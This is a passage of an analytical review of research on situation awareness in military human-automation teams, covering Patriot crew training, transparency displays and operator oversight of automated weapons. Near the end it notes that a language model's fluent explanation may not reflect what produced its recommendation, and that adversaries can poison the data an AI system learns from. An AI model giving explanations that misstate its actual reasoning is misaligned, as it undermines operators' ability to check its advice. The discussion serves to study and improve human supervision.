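Dekker worries most about the courts. He describes a case in which the Crown argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. The operator went to prison. Some researchers defend terms such as awareness as research tools that need not represent anything in the world. Dekker calls this defence a "run for moral cover", because prosecutors treat awareness as something real that people have a duty to maintain. He fears that almost anyone could fail in this duty, since there is always some fact that a person did not know.

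He is right that researchers should care how others use their terms, but "loss of awareness" probably does less harm than he suggests. He accepts that the operator might have gone to prison even without it, though on a different charge. Courts also have older ways of blaming people for what they failed to notice, as a case in Australia shows.

In June 2007 a truck and a passenger train collided at a level crossing near Kerang, in Victoria, killing 11 people on the train. The official investigators concluded that the train, the truck, the road and the warning devices had not contributed to the collision, and that the truck driver had not responded adequately to the warnings "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged him on the basis that he had failed to keep a proper lookout, which is much the same as accusing him of losing awareness, but a jury acquitted him.

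*Broken components versus broken systems*, by Salmon, Walker and Stanton, draws on the same investigation report but concludes that the system, rather than the driver, lost awareness. Information about earlier near misses at the crossing had not spread through the rail system. The risk assessment method did not raise enough concern to get barriers installed sooner, and money for upgrades was short. Objects near the crossing hid the train. The driver had used the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train, and thought that the warning lights were not flashing.

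Their account is more useful than "reasons not determined" because it identifies things that someone could change. They are less convincing on the repairs. They dismiss the boom gates and warnings that the authorities later added as an attempt to fix a driver whom the industry considered broken. But they themselves blame the delay in fitting barriers. Gates protect against any inattentive driver, so fitting them seems to be the kind of repair that should follow from an analysis of the system.

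### Awareness in a system

The idea that a system can have or lose awareness comes from distributed situation awareness, the main alternative to Endsley's account. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) illustrates it with a fire crew. A handheld device detects toxic gas and compares the level with a threshold. A firefighter reads the device, realises he is at risk and pauses in a doorway. His commander sees the pause, concludes there is a danger and pulls the crew back.

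The commander never saw the reading, and the device has no information about the crew. In this account, awareness belongs to the whole system, including the device. Its members need compatible pictures of the situation that suit their different jobs, but not identical ones. One member can make up for another's lapse, and it helps if each person knows who is likely to know what.

To study a larger system, Stanton and colleagues visited a Royal Navy school that had simulators of a frigate's operations room. Observers sat behind the officers and listened to their radio circuits during air, surface and submarine threats. The researchers also interviewed an expert about the decisions in each scenario, extracted the main ideas from the answers, and drew them as a network. It had 64 items, 12 of which had at least five links. Intelligence was a central item only during planning, while the enemy's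 intent mattered in five of the seven tasks.

Such a network shows what people in an operations room need to know and when, and researchers can build it without interrupting their work. But it doesn't show whether their beliefs are correct. A network built from conversations aboard the Vincennes would have included the aircraft's identity, altitude and intent, and the crew was wrong about all three.

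The approach doesn't fully escape the earlier criticisms either. Stanton and colleagues write that the network represents an ideal set of knowledge and is probably best constructed afterwards, which invites hindsight. Salmon and colleagues claim to remove the circularity by attributing the loss of awareness to the system, since they hold that awareness emerges from systems. This replaces the person with the system but offers no new evidence. The practical benefit is that someone who asks why a system failed is more likely to look at the designers and the procedures.

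### The same screen for everyone

*Distributed Situation Awareness* (Salmon, 2008) applied the approach to a new British digital system for planning land battles. Staff had previously planned with paper maps, transparent overlays and whiteboards, working through seven questions. Salmon's networks contained 12 to 35 items per question with the paper method, and 19 to 68 in two exercises with the digital system. For the first question, about the enemy and the ground, the number rose from 12 to 66 in one exercise and 68 in the other.

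Many of the new items concerned the software, such as the screen's resolution and the zoom, and little of the increase came from knowing more about the battle. One planner said that zooming in lost the shape of the ground, while zooming out lost the detail. Salmon acknowledges that he also had richer data for the digital exercises, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Still, the networks suggest that the staff also had to keep track of the system meant to improve their awareness.

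The system also gave everyone the same interface, whatever their job. In the headquarters Salmon observed, engineers studied the ground to see how it would affect both sides' movements, while intelligence staff studied it to judge the enemy threat. Each group had to search through tools and information meant for others. Salmon recommends displays tailored to each role. *Is it really better to share?* (2010) develops the argument that team members' awareness should be compatible rather than identical.

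Military writers had often promised that "shared situational awareness" would give everyone the same picture and help armies to decide faster. In *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness*, a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Nofi (2000) complained that almost everyone working on it assumed its meaning was already clear. One political scientist, without defining the term, had written that the networks providing such awareness might mark a new age of history.

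In 1998, two US generals told the Senate that situational awareness meant knowing where you are, where your friends are and where the enemy is. Nofi objected that a commander also needs to know about plans, logistics, the command structure and much else. The definition matters in practice because nobody can test whether a network provides shared awareness without first deciding what that is. A vague promise of shared awareness can also shift blame, because a headquarters that believes its network gives everyone the full picture will find it easier to fault an officer who missed something on the screen.

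### Two ways to repair a headquarters

Endsley defines shared awareness as agreement only on what team members all need to know, so her account doesn't call for identical screens. Salmon notes that a 2002 study of a US Army brigade, which Endsley co-wrote, also recommended tailored displays, with some information about what the other officers knew. Endsley and Salmon differ more on where to look for a fault and how to check the repair.

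Suppose the engineers in a brigade headquarters know that a bridge can't carry tanks, but the operations officer sends tanks across it. On Endsley's account, the officer lacked a fact he needed for his decision. The remedy is to show the bridge's limit on his display or train him to ask about it. Researchers could then freeze an exercise and ask him what the bridge can carry.

On the distributed account, the headquarters already had the fact but did not bring it to the decision in time. The fix might be a rule that an engineer must approve every route before it becomes final. The operations officer would not need to learn the limit himself, and researchers would check whether each route had gone to an engineer. The rule frees the officer's attention for other things, but it fails if the engineer is absent or the communications link breaks.

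Endsley objects that if awareness belongs to the whole system, it seems to be enough for the necessary knowledge to exist somewhere in it. In her view, displays and computers are sources of awareness but have none themselves, and information that the decision maker doesn't know is not part of his awareness. Supporters of the distributed account can reply that they also want information to reach the right place, which is why they study the exchanges between people and equipment. The reply is fair, but her objection is a useful warning to anyone who certifies a weapon, because Aegis had the correct altitude of Flight 655 throughout and the captain still fired.

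## Can people be trained to supervise automated weapons?

People can learn to judge a machine's proposals better, sometimes within an hour. It is much less clear whether training can prepare a crew to notice when a weapon that is nearly always right makes a mistake late in a quiet shift. US Army researchers have made many recommendations since the Patriot shootings of 2003, but the Army had adopted only some of them by 2017. A trial of one new course relied mostly on soldiers' ratings of themselves.

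### What drill leaves out

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, contrast setting up a Patriot battery with fighting an air battle. Setup follows a fixed sequence, so an instructor can check each step against a list and time the crew. In an air battle, the next step depends on what the crew sees, and different choices can work equally well. The Army trained crews for both in much the same way, and a trainee could pass the test for every separate task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle.

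Drill can also teach the wrong habit. A supervisor has to know when to disagree with the system, but a crew that practises engaging promptly whenever the system recommends it is practising following its recommendations.

Supervising an automated weapon depends partly on knowing when it is likely to fail. Crews need to know how reliable it usually is, what causes its errors and which conditions make them more likely. For example, a Patriot crew might accept a ballistic missile track in ordinary conditions but want confirmation when nearby radars could be causing interference. Developers have to find such weaknesses by testing the system until it fails, and then tell the crews about them. However, Hawley and colleagues are not sure that even well-prepared operators could adjust their trust this way.

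A supervisor also has to recognise a wrong output when no alarm sounds. He might notice that a supposed missile is flying too slowly, but only if he knows how fast such missiles fly. People learn these patterns by seeing many examples, and automation can hide the examples. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that software that filters information can stop experts from using their skill and novices from acquiring it.

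Finally, operators have to keep up manual skills that they rarely use. On older equipment, they could progress from easy manual tasks to harder ones, but a highly automated system may have no easy tasks to start with. Hawley and colleagues ask whether crews should start on a less automated system, but don't answer. It seems worth trying, since trainees could classify tracks themselves before seeing the machine's classification.

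### A simulator that is always right

Training with a machine that never makes mistakes would probably encourage complacency. Suppose the machine classifies every target correctly in 200 simulated engagements. A trainee who approves each classification immediately will get as many right as one who checks them all, and will score better if speed counts. The instructor can't tell from the results which of them would have caught an error.

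Adding errors helps, but the instructor has to decide how many. If the real system errs once in 1,000 engagements, a realistic set of 200 has only about an 18% chance of containing any error, so instructors have to exaggerate the error rate. If they make 40 of the 200 classifications wrong, trainees will get plenty of practice but may come to distrust a system that is usually right, and hesitate when a real missile is approaching. Telling them the true rate would reduce this risk somewhat.

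The errors also have to be unfamiliar. Hawley and colleagues warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to exercises, because crews would learn to handle those events as another routine. They estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees start to recognise it and play it like a game. Trainees also need to hear why a decision was right or wrong, since someone who guessed correctly learns little from being told only that the aircraft was hostile.

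The laboratory evidence that Hawley and colleagues summarise is only indirectly relevant to this. In 2005 Christopher Wickens and two colleagues reported that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them beforehand about the nature and source of its errors. That supports telling crews about a weapon's weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether practising with deliberate failures works better than a warning. They also reported that automation that was right less than 75% of the time was worse than none, but this threshold doesn't help much with weapons, where one mistake can outweigh many successes.

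A warning may not lead to the right action either. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 US Navy training manual, published three years after the Vincennes shot down an airliner, which tells sailors that their identification equipment may be faulty. The manual tells them to get other units to investigate an aircraft that doesn't reply correctly, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who follows this advice will shoot despite doubting the equipment. Training people to doubt their equipment therefore has to cover what to do when there is no time to check, and commanders have to decide whether they would rather risk shooting down a harmless aircraft or letting an enemy attack.

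### How much practice is enough?

Hawley and colleagues thought that Patriot training was far too short. Drawing on research into expertise, they put the minimum for turning a novice into an entry-level expert at 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. They compared Patriot crews with people in similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot fire control officer | About 8 months |
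| US Patriot fire control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot fire control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller handling aircraft between airports | 28 to 40 months |

All four figures include time spent learning on the job. The American assistants' classroom course lasted 19 weeks, and more than half of it covered maintenance.

The comparison makes the American training look limited, but it doesn't show that longer training prevents mistaken launches, because Hawley and colleagues give no error rates for the Israeli crews. Air traffic controllers also practise their real job every working day, whereas a Patriot crew may go a whole deployment without firing. The crew must get most of its practice from simulation, so the content of the exercises matters at least as much as their number. Two years of repeating set drills would probably improve mainly how well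 crews perform those drills.

Hawley and colleagues also say that hours of practice are not enough without an expert who watches closely and corrects mistakes. Much of the training they saw in Patriot units was closer to free play, in which crews worked through a scenario with little supervision.

### What the Army changed

New Patriot software, meant to fix many of the problems of 2003, provided an early test of the Army's response. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) describes how a unit trained for the software's trial between autumn 2005 and summer 2006. The unit completed its training events, but its individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to qualify the users of such systems, and requalify them when necessary. The Patriot case is a good reason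 to base any such qualification on performance rather than on completing the training.

According to Hawley, the Army had accepted by 2017 that Patriot is not always right and had added oversight to the system's firing decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews to query the system to check its classifications. But the Army had not made training much longer, and had mostly added material to old courses instead of adopting the new approaches that researchers recommended. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

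Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, particularly when crews met unscripted situations they had not trained for. He gives no figures, but his account is consistent with crews having learned about the surprises of 2003 without becoming much better at handling new ones.

Some of the Army's training was less predictable. For *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017), Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings watched a specialist team prepare and certify battalions for overseas missions. Crews fought three or four simulated battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and reviewed each one afterwards. The team added unfamiliar but plausible events, sometimes at short notice, and some scenarios included faulty equipment or communications. This training was close to what the Defense Science Board had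 recommended after 2003. But crews reached this stage only after earlier certifications, for which they often repeated set drills until they were proficient.

The trainer named in the title is a computer course for newer crew members. Soldiers look at still images of a radar screen, choose what to do and pick the facts that influenced their decision. The program compares their choices with those of experienced Patriot specialists. The problems include unidentified aircraft, several attackers at once, and deciding whether to repair a fault or keep fighting.

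Twenty soldiers tried the course, which took them a little over two hours. Afterwards, they rated their skills significantly higher, in the statistical sense, in six of 11 areas, including setting priorities and anticipating what hostile aircraft would do. Their average rating for countering a wrong classification, the skill most relevant to the events of 2003, rose from 3.7 to 4.3 out of 7, but this increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

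This trial, which Graves and colleagues call a validation, mainly shows that soldiers could use the course and generally thought well of it. It had no comparison group, and the soldiers gave both their "before" and "after" ratings at the end, when they knew the course was supposed to have helped. Their scores fell from 76% in the first module to 48% in the last, but the problems became harder, so the scores don't show whether anyone learned.

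Some soldiers disputed the specialists' answers, and one commenter pointed out that a battery's own procedures could lead to different choices. Graves and colleagues accept that such problems have no absolutely correct answer. A trainee's score therefore partly reflects how closely his answers match the specialists', which is a slight problem for a course meant to develop independent judgement.

### Six skills and seven proposals

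Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They identified six key skills for supervisory control: working as a crew, making decisions, interpreting information, maintaining situational awareness, operating the system and staying vigilant.

The interviewees also ranked eight problems by how much damage each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, at 6.9. Automation bias had the second lowest, at 3.0.

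This result is surprising after the events of 2003. Most of the soldiers said their training had stressed the dangers of automation bias so much that they would not simply defer to the system. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own complacency. Warrant officers, who specialise in the system, seemed more worried about automation bias than the others, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

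The soldiers had a good reason to put understanding first. A crew member who doesn't know how the system works can't tell when to question it, so ignorance can look like excessive trust. The 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18 fits this explanation fairly well, since the officer who gave the fatal order did not realise what it would do.

Drzymala and colleagues propose seven changes to training:

1. Create standard measures of supervisory skills, to use alongside results such as missiles destroyed.
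2. Teach why the system behaves as it does, including its limits, as well as how to operate it.
3. Help trainees to build an early mental model of how the system, the crew and the chain of command fit together.
4. Hold team exercises away from the equipment, where crews can think through the indirect consequences of their actions.
5. Teach crews how to divide their work and coordinate before they start full exercises.
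6. Teach which information contributes to awareness, where it comes from and how crews share it.
7. Train crew members in each other's roles before they deploy.

The study does not test any of these proposals or report that the Army had adopted them. The second proposal probably matters most for the crews, who said they had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly on deployment. The first matters most for research, because without an agreed measure of awareness it is hard to tell whether the other six proposals work. Some interviewees said that evaluators could observe a crew's awareness directly, while others said that evaluators could only infer it.

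None of the proposals mainly addresses vigilance. Drzymala and colleagues explain that vigilance is hard to train at home, because operators rarely watch a screen for long periods until they deploy, when they typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time. In an email that Hawley quotes, the general who asked for the Patriot inquiry described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A simulated battle of 20 to 45 minutes gives crews practice at the panic but not the boredom, and they know that an attack is coming. A unit could run long, quiet shifts and insert one false classification at an unannounced hour, but crews would spend many hours practising a single decision, and shorter shifts might do more good.

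### Forty aircrew and a simulated drone

An experiment by researchers at the French Air and Space Force academy provides firmer evidence that practice can help, because it measured errors and had a comparison group. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) examines how aircrew judge targets proposed by drones that will fly alongside future fighters.

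Forty military aircrew, averaging about 24 years old, flew a low-level route in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds they saw a picture containing a target and a reference object, with a statement about where one was in relation to the other. The statement was presented as a drone's proposal, and they had up to ten seconds to judge whether it was correct.

After this flight, 18 of them spent about 45 minutes making 160 similar judgements on an ordinary computer. After each one, the program showed whether they were right and displayed a compass to help them see why. The other 22 had no practice. Both groups flew again a day later.

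| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Did not practise | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

Half of the statements were false, so guessing every time would produce an error rate of about 50%. Before practice, both groups performed at about chance, so they were hardly checking the proposals in any useful sense. An error rate of 25% is what we would expect from someone who knows the answer half the time and guesses the rest. This is a substantial improvement for 45 minutes' work, but still far too high for decisions about whom to attack.

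The group that practised improved by 15 percentage points more than the comparison group. The published test result implies a plausible range of about 4 to 26 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small. Hurault and colleagues do not say whether they assigned people to the groups at random. The comparison group did nothing between the flights, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the feedback rather than from seeing more of the pictures.

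Hurault and colleagues tested participants only a day after practice, on the same kind of judgement they had practised, and did not test the skill in a real aircraft. They also do not report how well the participants flew. Some may have judged the targets better by paying less attention to the terrain, which would be dangerous at low altitude.

The experiment also tested spatial judgement more than supervision of AI. Participants had no reason to trust a drone that was wrong half the time, so they could hardly become complacent. The false statements also followed no pattern of machine failure that participants could learn to expect.

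A real system would be right much more often, which makes the supervisor's task harder in one respect. Suppose it makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and a crew member misjudges 25% of both the right and the wrong ones. He would catch 15 of the errors but also reject 245 correct proposals. An air force would probably tell him to stop checking, or he would give up on his own. To be useful, he would have to reject correct proposals very rarely and still catch most of the wrong ones. Trainers would need to score the two kinds of mistake separately, but the French study reports only the total.

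## Can displays keep a person and an AI system aware of each other?

Training can teach a crew when a machine tends to fail, but not whether it is failing now. To know that, the crew needs a display that shows the state of the machine as well as the battlefield. In some experiments, such displays have helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In others, they have made no difference or even worsened people's grasp of the situation. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the extra information is relevant to the decision and whether people have time to read it. There is far less evidence on giving the machine information about the person.

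### What a supervisor needs to know

Suppose an officer is supervising four drones searching a valley, and his map shows no enemy vehicles. The valley may be empty, or a drone's thermal camera may have failed an hour ago. To interpret the map, he needs to know whether the cameras are working. He also needs to know where the drones will go next and what would make them turn back.

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley divides the awareness such work requires into three kinds. Awareness of the task covers the valley and any vehicles in it. Awareness of the AI covers what the drones are doing, how reliable they are in present conditions, and what information or equipment they lack. Awareness of the teamwork covers who is responsible for what. Nobody monitors the road if the officer believes the software is doing it but the settings assign that job to him.

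Endsley also separates transparency from explanation. Transparency shows people what a system is doing now and what it will do next. Explanation mainly shows them why it did something, which improves their mental model of it for next time. The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), a chapter of an American study of military teams that include AI, makes the same distinction. Its committee expects decisions in fast operations to depend mainly on transparency, because people won't have time to absorb an explanation until afterwards.

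Some researchers think people in combat will be too busy even to use transparency information and so will have to learn how the system works beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, when they review the mission. But a system that keeps learning may no longer work the way it did when they trained with it, so they probably need some information during the task.

### Three levels of transparency

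*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out a model for designing such displays. It uses Endsley's three levels of awareness to organize what a person needs to know about the machine. Level 1 is the machine's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is what it predicts will happen, with the chance of success and the uncertainty.

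Imagine that a patrol reports an abandoned truck on a bridge, and planning software proposes sending a drone to inspect it. The display might look like this:

| Level | What the officer would see |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Inspect the truck on the bridge. Send Drone B along the river. (A dashed line marks the route, and a gauge shows B's fuel.) |
| 2. Reasoning | Drone A is closer but has no thermal camera, and there is fog at the bridge. The river route avoids a reported anti-aircraft gun. |
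| 3. Outcomes and uncertainty | B should arrive in 11 to 16 minutes, with enough fuel to return. The fog report is three hours old. If the fog has cleared, A could do the job in five minutes. |

With only the first level, the officer sees that the software has passed over the closer drone, and he may reject a good plan because it looks like a mistake. The second level shows him the reason, and the third shows that the reason depends on an old report. If a soldier near the bridge has just told him the sky is clear, he can reject the plan and send Drone A.

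Chen and colleagues don't think every display needs all three levels. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. That is plausible for routine choices, but in this example the officer would then see a warning about fog without knowing why fog mattered.

They also suggest using graphics so the officer has less to read. A drone that could arrive sooner might have a larger icon, and one without the right equipment might have a fainter icon. Drone A would then appear large but faint, and the officer could see at a glance why the software had not chosen it.

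Uncertainty is harder to show. A rise in reliability from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using ranges or pictures rather than single probabilities. They also recommend presenting military outcomes as chances of success, since people tend to take bigger risks when a choice is framed as avoiding a loss. The second recommendation seems doubtful for a weapon, because an officer who reads that a target is 95% likely to be hostile may not think hard about the other 5%. It would be easy to show both figures.

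Such a display should lower people's trust in a system if it reveals that the system is unreliable, so increasing trust is not its purpose. Chen and colleagues count accepting a correct proposal and overriding a wrong one as successes, and accepting a wrong proposal and overriding a correct one as failures. They add a fifth outcome, in which the person rightly overrides the machine but then makes a mistake of their own. For example, the officer might be right to reject Drone B but send another without enough fuel to return.

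### Testing the model

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. In three out of eight missions, outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent made Plan A the wrong choice.

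Every participant did eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the software's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also added the software's uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, covers this study and four similar ones. The results below come from that review, with the first row calculated from the gains it reports.

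| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons helped people both accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Showing uncertainty helped them reject wrong plans but made no significant difference to how often they accepted correct ones. Overall, participants chose correctly in about 68% of missions with the basic display and 86% with the fullest. Always choosing Plan A would have been correct in 62.5% of missions, so people with the basic display did only slightly better than that.

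Response time and workload did not differ between the displays, so the improvement seemed to have no drawback. Participants also trusted the software's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one. The software was equally reliable throughout, so the extra trust is not a benefit in itself. However, participants also rejected more of the wrong plans, so the extra trust did not make them more gullible.

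These are good results, but the experiment favored the displays in two ways. The supporting information they showed was always accurate, even when the recommended plan was wrong. Participants also had the outside information that exposed the errors, so they mainly had to notice that the software had left something out. If a classifier mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher, its supervisor may have no such information, and a display of the classifier's reasons may only repeat the mistake. Even with the fullest display, participants accepted about one wrong plan in five, although the software was wrong often enough to give them good reason to check.

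Mercado and colleagues also did not measure awareness, which the model is supposed to improve. Only one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review measured it. In that study, by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a simulated robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation and asked SAGAT-style questions about the robot's status, its reasoning and the outcomes it predicted. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predictions best when the display included its predictions. This is not very surprising, because that display had shown them the answers to the questions about predictions. When the display also showed uncertainty, awareness was no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays.

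### When more information hurts

Bhaskara also describes an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues in which participants guided a convoy while software recommended changes to its route. When the software gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave how old that information was, such as one hour, most of this benefit disappeared.

That doesn't fit well with the bridge example, where the age of the fog report was the most useful item on the screen. But the officer there had a fresh report to compare it with. Without one, a person has to know how quickly such reports go out of date to judge whether an hour-old report is still reliable. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had made the situation more ambiguous. A note that fog in the area usually clears within two hours might have helped more than the report's age alone.

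A US Army study from November 2025, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, found a more serious problem. In the study, 24 Army aviators did four simulated cockpit tasks at once: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target with a joystick and keeping fuel tanks at the right level. Software could take over some of the work. In two of the four sessions, its display showed more about what the automation was doing and why.

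The fuller display raised the aviators' workload and made them less efficient at multitasking. They also showed less comprehension and projection. This awareness result is less clear than the workload result and needs some caution, because the study reports it inconsistently and one table lists the fuller display as supporting projection.

These results probably differ from Mercado and colleagues' because the participants had different tasks. Mercado's participants were choosing between two plans, and the extra information helped them choose. The aviators already had four tasks they could not postpone, and the display gave them a fifth thing to look at. Vogl and colleagues recommend simpler displays for the busiest parts of a mission, with more detail in training or on request. That seems sensible, although a busy person may not realise that he needs to request the detail.

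Other experiments on automated advice also disagree. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, people managing unmanned vehicles made faster and more accurate decisions with a more transparent display, and found the work less demanding. The researchers also told participants to slow down and check the information when they trusted the software too much or too little, but this did not make them more accurate. This suggests that on-screen warnings may not fix complacency.

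*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but with it people checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk missions. The paper presents this as a benefit, because people made equally good decisions with less effort. For a weapon, though, less checking is a benefit only if the display is reliable. High-risk missions, by contrast, led participants to check more and reject more of the automation's wrong advice.

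Two studies from 2025 suggest that the benefits of transparency depend on the person and the task. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency improved accuracy only among people who were better at controlling their attention. If that holds for soldiers, the same display could help some operators and not others. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that extra information helped only when the display also recommended a decision, perhaps because people need a recommendation to see which information matters. That finding complicates the earlier evidence that automation harms awareness less when it presents information and leaves the choice to the person.

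In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. But the National Academies cite a review in which Wickens and colleagues examined 15 studies and found significant support for transparency as a remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem. These findings may not conflict much, because transparency means different information in different studies, and an average can hide displays that help a lot in one task and get in the way in another.

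### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Explanations can also lead people to rely too heavily on automation, according to research cited by the National Academies. Two studies from 2019 suggest that this can happen even when the explanation adds nothing meaningful.

Their committee suggests why, using an account of trust by John Lee and Katrina See. People may trust a source because it makes them feel safe, because it behaves like others they have learned to trust, or because they understand its reasoning. Only the last of these depends directly on whether the reasoning is good. The committee gives the example of a system that people trust as they would a pilot because it talks like one.

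An operator can ask a language model why it recommended the river route and get a fluent answer in correct military terms. But the answer is more text from the same model, and it may not describe what produced the recommendation. The model might mention fog even if it would have recommended the same route without fog. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants could rely on the supporting information even when the plan was wrong.

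Developers can test, to some extent, whether a stated reason decided a model's recommendation. If the reason is fog, they can remove the fog report, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the fog was probably not the deciding reason. An operator with ten seconds to decide can't do this, so developers have to test the system before he uses it.

Another approach is to show people the situation instead of explaining the machine. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh gave 90 people recruited online advice from a mission computer and asked them to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. Some saw only the proposed flight path. Others also saw the satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of this second group had to answer questions about those details.

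Before they knew the computer's answer, people who had seen the conditions on Mars agreed with it about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with about 60% to 85% for people who had not seen them. After learning the computer's answer, every group agreed with it about 90% of the time. People who had not seen the conditions changed their minds more often to reach that level, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as relying too much on the computer.

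This interpretation goes a little too far, because the computer was always right. Anyone who switched to its answer made a better decision, and the groups ended up about equally accurate. Still, people who have formed a sound view of their own have something to compare with the computer's answer. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have used that view to catch a wrong answer.

### The machine's picture

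Communication between a person and a machine can also fail because the machine has too little information about the person. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), another chapter of the same study, describes three models that an AI system may need to keep up to date:

- **The task:** the current goals and plans, how far the work has got, and who is responsible for each part.
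- **The human teammate:** the person's state, such as whether he is tired or has too much to do.
- **Itself:** how well it is performing and where its limits are, so that it can attach accurate confidence to its outputs and alert a person when it needs help.

The committee calls the last of these "AI self-awareness", but says that the term does not imply consciousness.

The aviators' experiment shows how a model of the person might work. Vogl and colleagues modelled the workload of 192 combinations of cockpit tasks. Their software used these models to estimate how busy a pilot had been over the past ten seconds and would be five seconds later. If the estimate was too high, the software picked the task whose removal should reduce the workload most. It then either suggested that the pilot hand over the task or took it over automatically.

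The aviators understood the situation much better when they could choose whether to hand over tasks. They also spent less time watching the tasks they had handed over, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as a sign of appropriate trust. But asking takes time, and a pilot who has lost consciousness can't answer. It seems reasonable for software to ask by default and to take control without asking only in emergencies the pilot has agreed to beforehand.

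The software also had very little information about the pilot because it did not observe him. It would have given the same estimate for an exhausted aviator and a fresh one if they faced the same tasks. Vogl and colleagues chose this method because signals such as heart rate and pupil size are noisy and differ between people. According to the National Academies, it is an open question whether a machine's awareness of its operator improves results. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined information passing from people to machines than from machines to people.

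A system's estimate of its own reliability can be wrong when people most need it. If software assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 classifications, about 90 should be right, and engineers can check this on familiar data. But if the army sends the system to a country with different vehicles and only 60 out of 100 are right, the display may still show 90%, because the software has no measure of how unfamiliar the vehicles are. The National Academies call for research on how to warn people in such cases.

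### Two pictures that don't match

A person's and an AI system's pictures of a situation may not match even when both are accurate, because people and machines get their information from different sources and interpret it differently. For example, a drone's thermal camera might detect heat from an engine in a barn that a soldier on the ground can't see. The soldier may have talked to the farmer who just parked his tractor there, but the drone's software has no record of that conversation.

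Differences in concepts are harder to notice. An officer who sees a road marked "clear" on a map may think his trucks can use it safely. The software may apply that label whenever its sensors have detected no vehicle for ten minutes, which doesn't rule out buried mines. A convoy commander could be killed because the officer and the software use the same word differently. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that shared awareness takes more than sharing information, since two parties can draw contradictory conclusions from the same report.

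A partial remedy is to show what the machine's labels mean and the evidence for them. "No vehicles detected in the past ten minutes; no search for mines" is much harder to misread than "clear", though it is longer.

An adversary can also corrupt both pictures at once. If he jams a sensor, the screen may go blank, and people will realise that something is wrong. The National Academies warn of subtler attacks, in which he alters the data passing through the network or the data from which an AI system learns. Suppose he inserts false positions for a column of tanks. The software plans around them, and its display gives them as the reason for the plan. The officer sees the same positions on his map, so he and the software agree, but only because both are relying on the same false data.

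Transparency helps here if it shows where the information came from. Bhaskara describes US Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons's example of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can discount the robot's conclusions if an enemy has interfered with the sensors. The operator still needs a source the enemy hasn't tampered with, such as a patrol that can go and look.

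### Is the machine a teammate?

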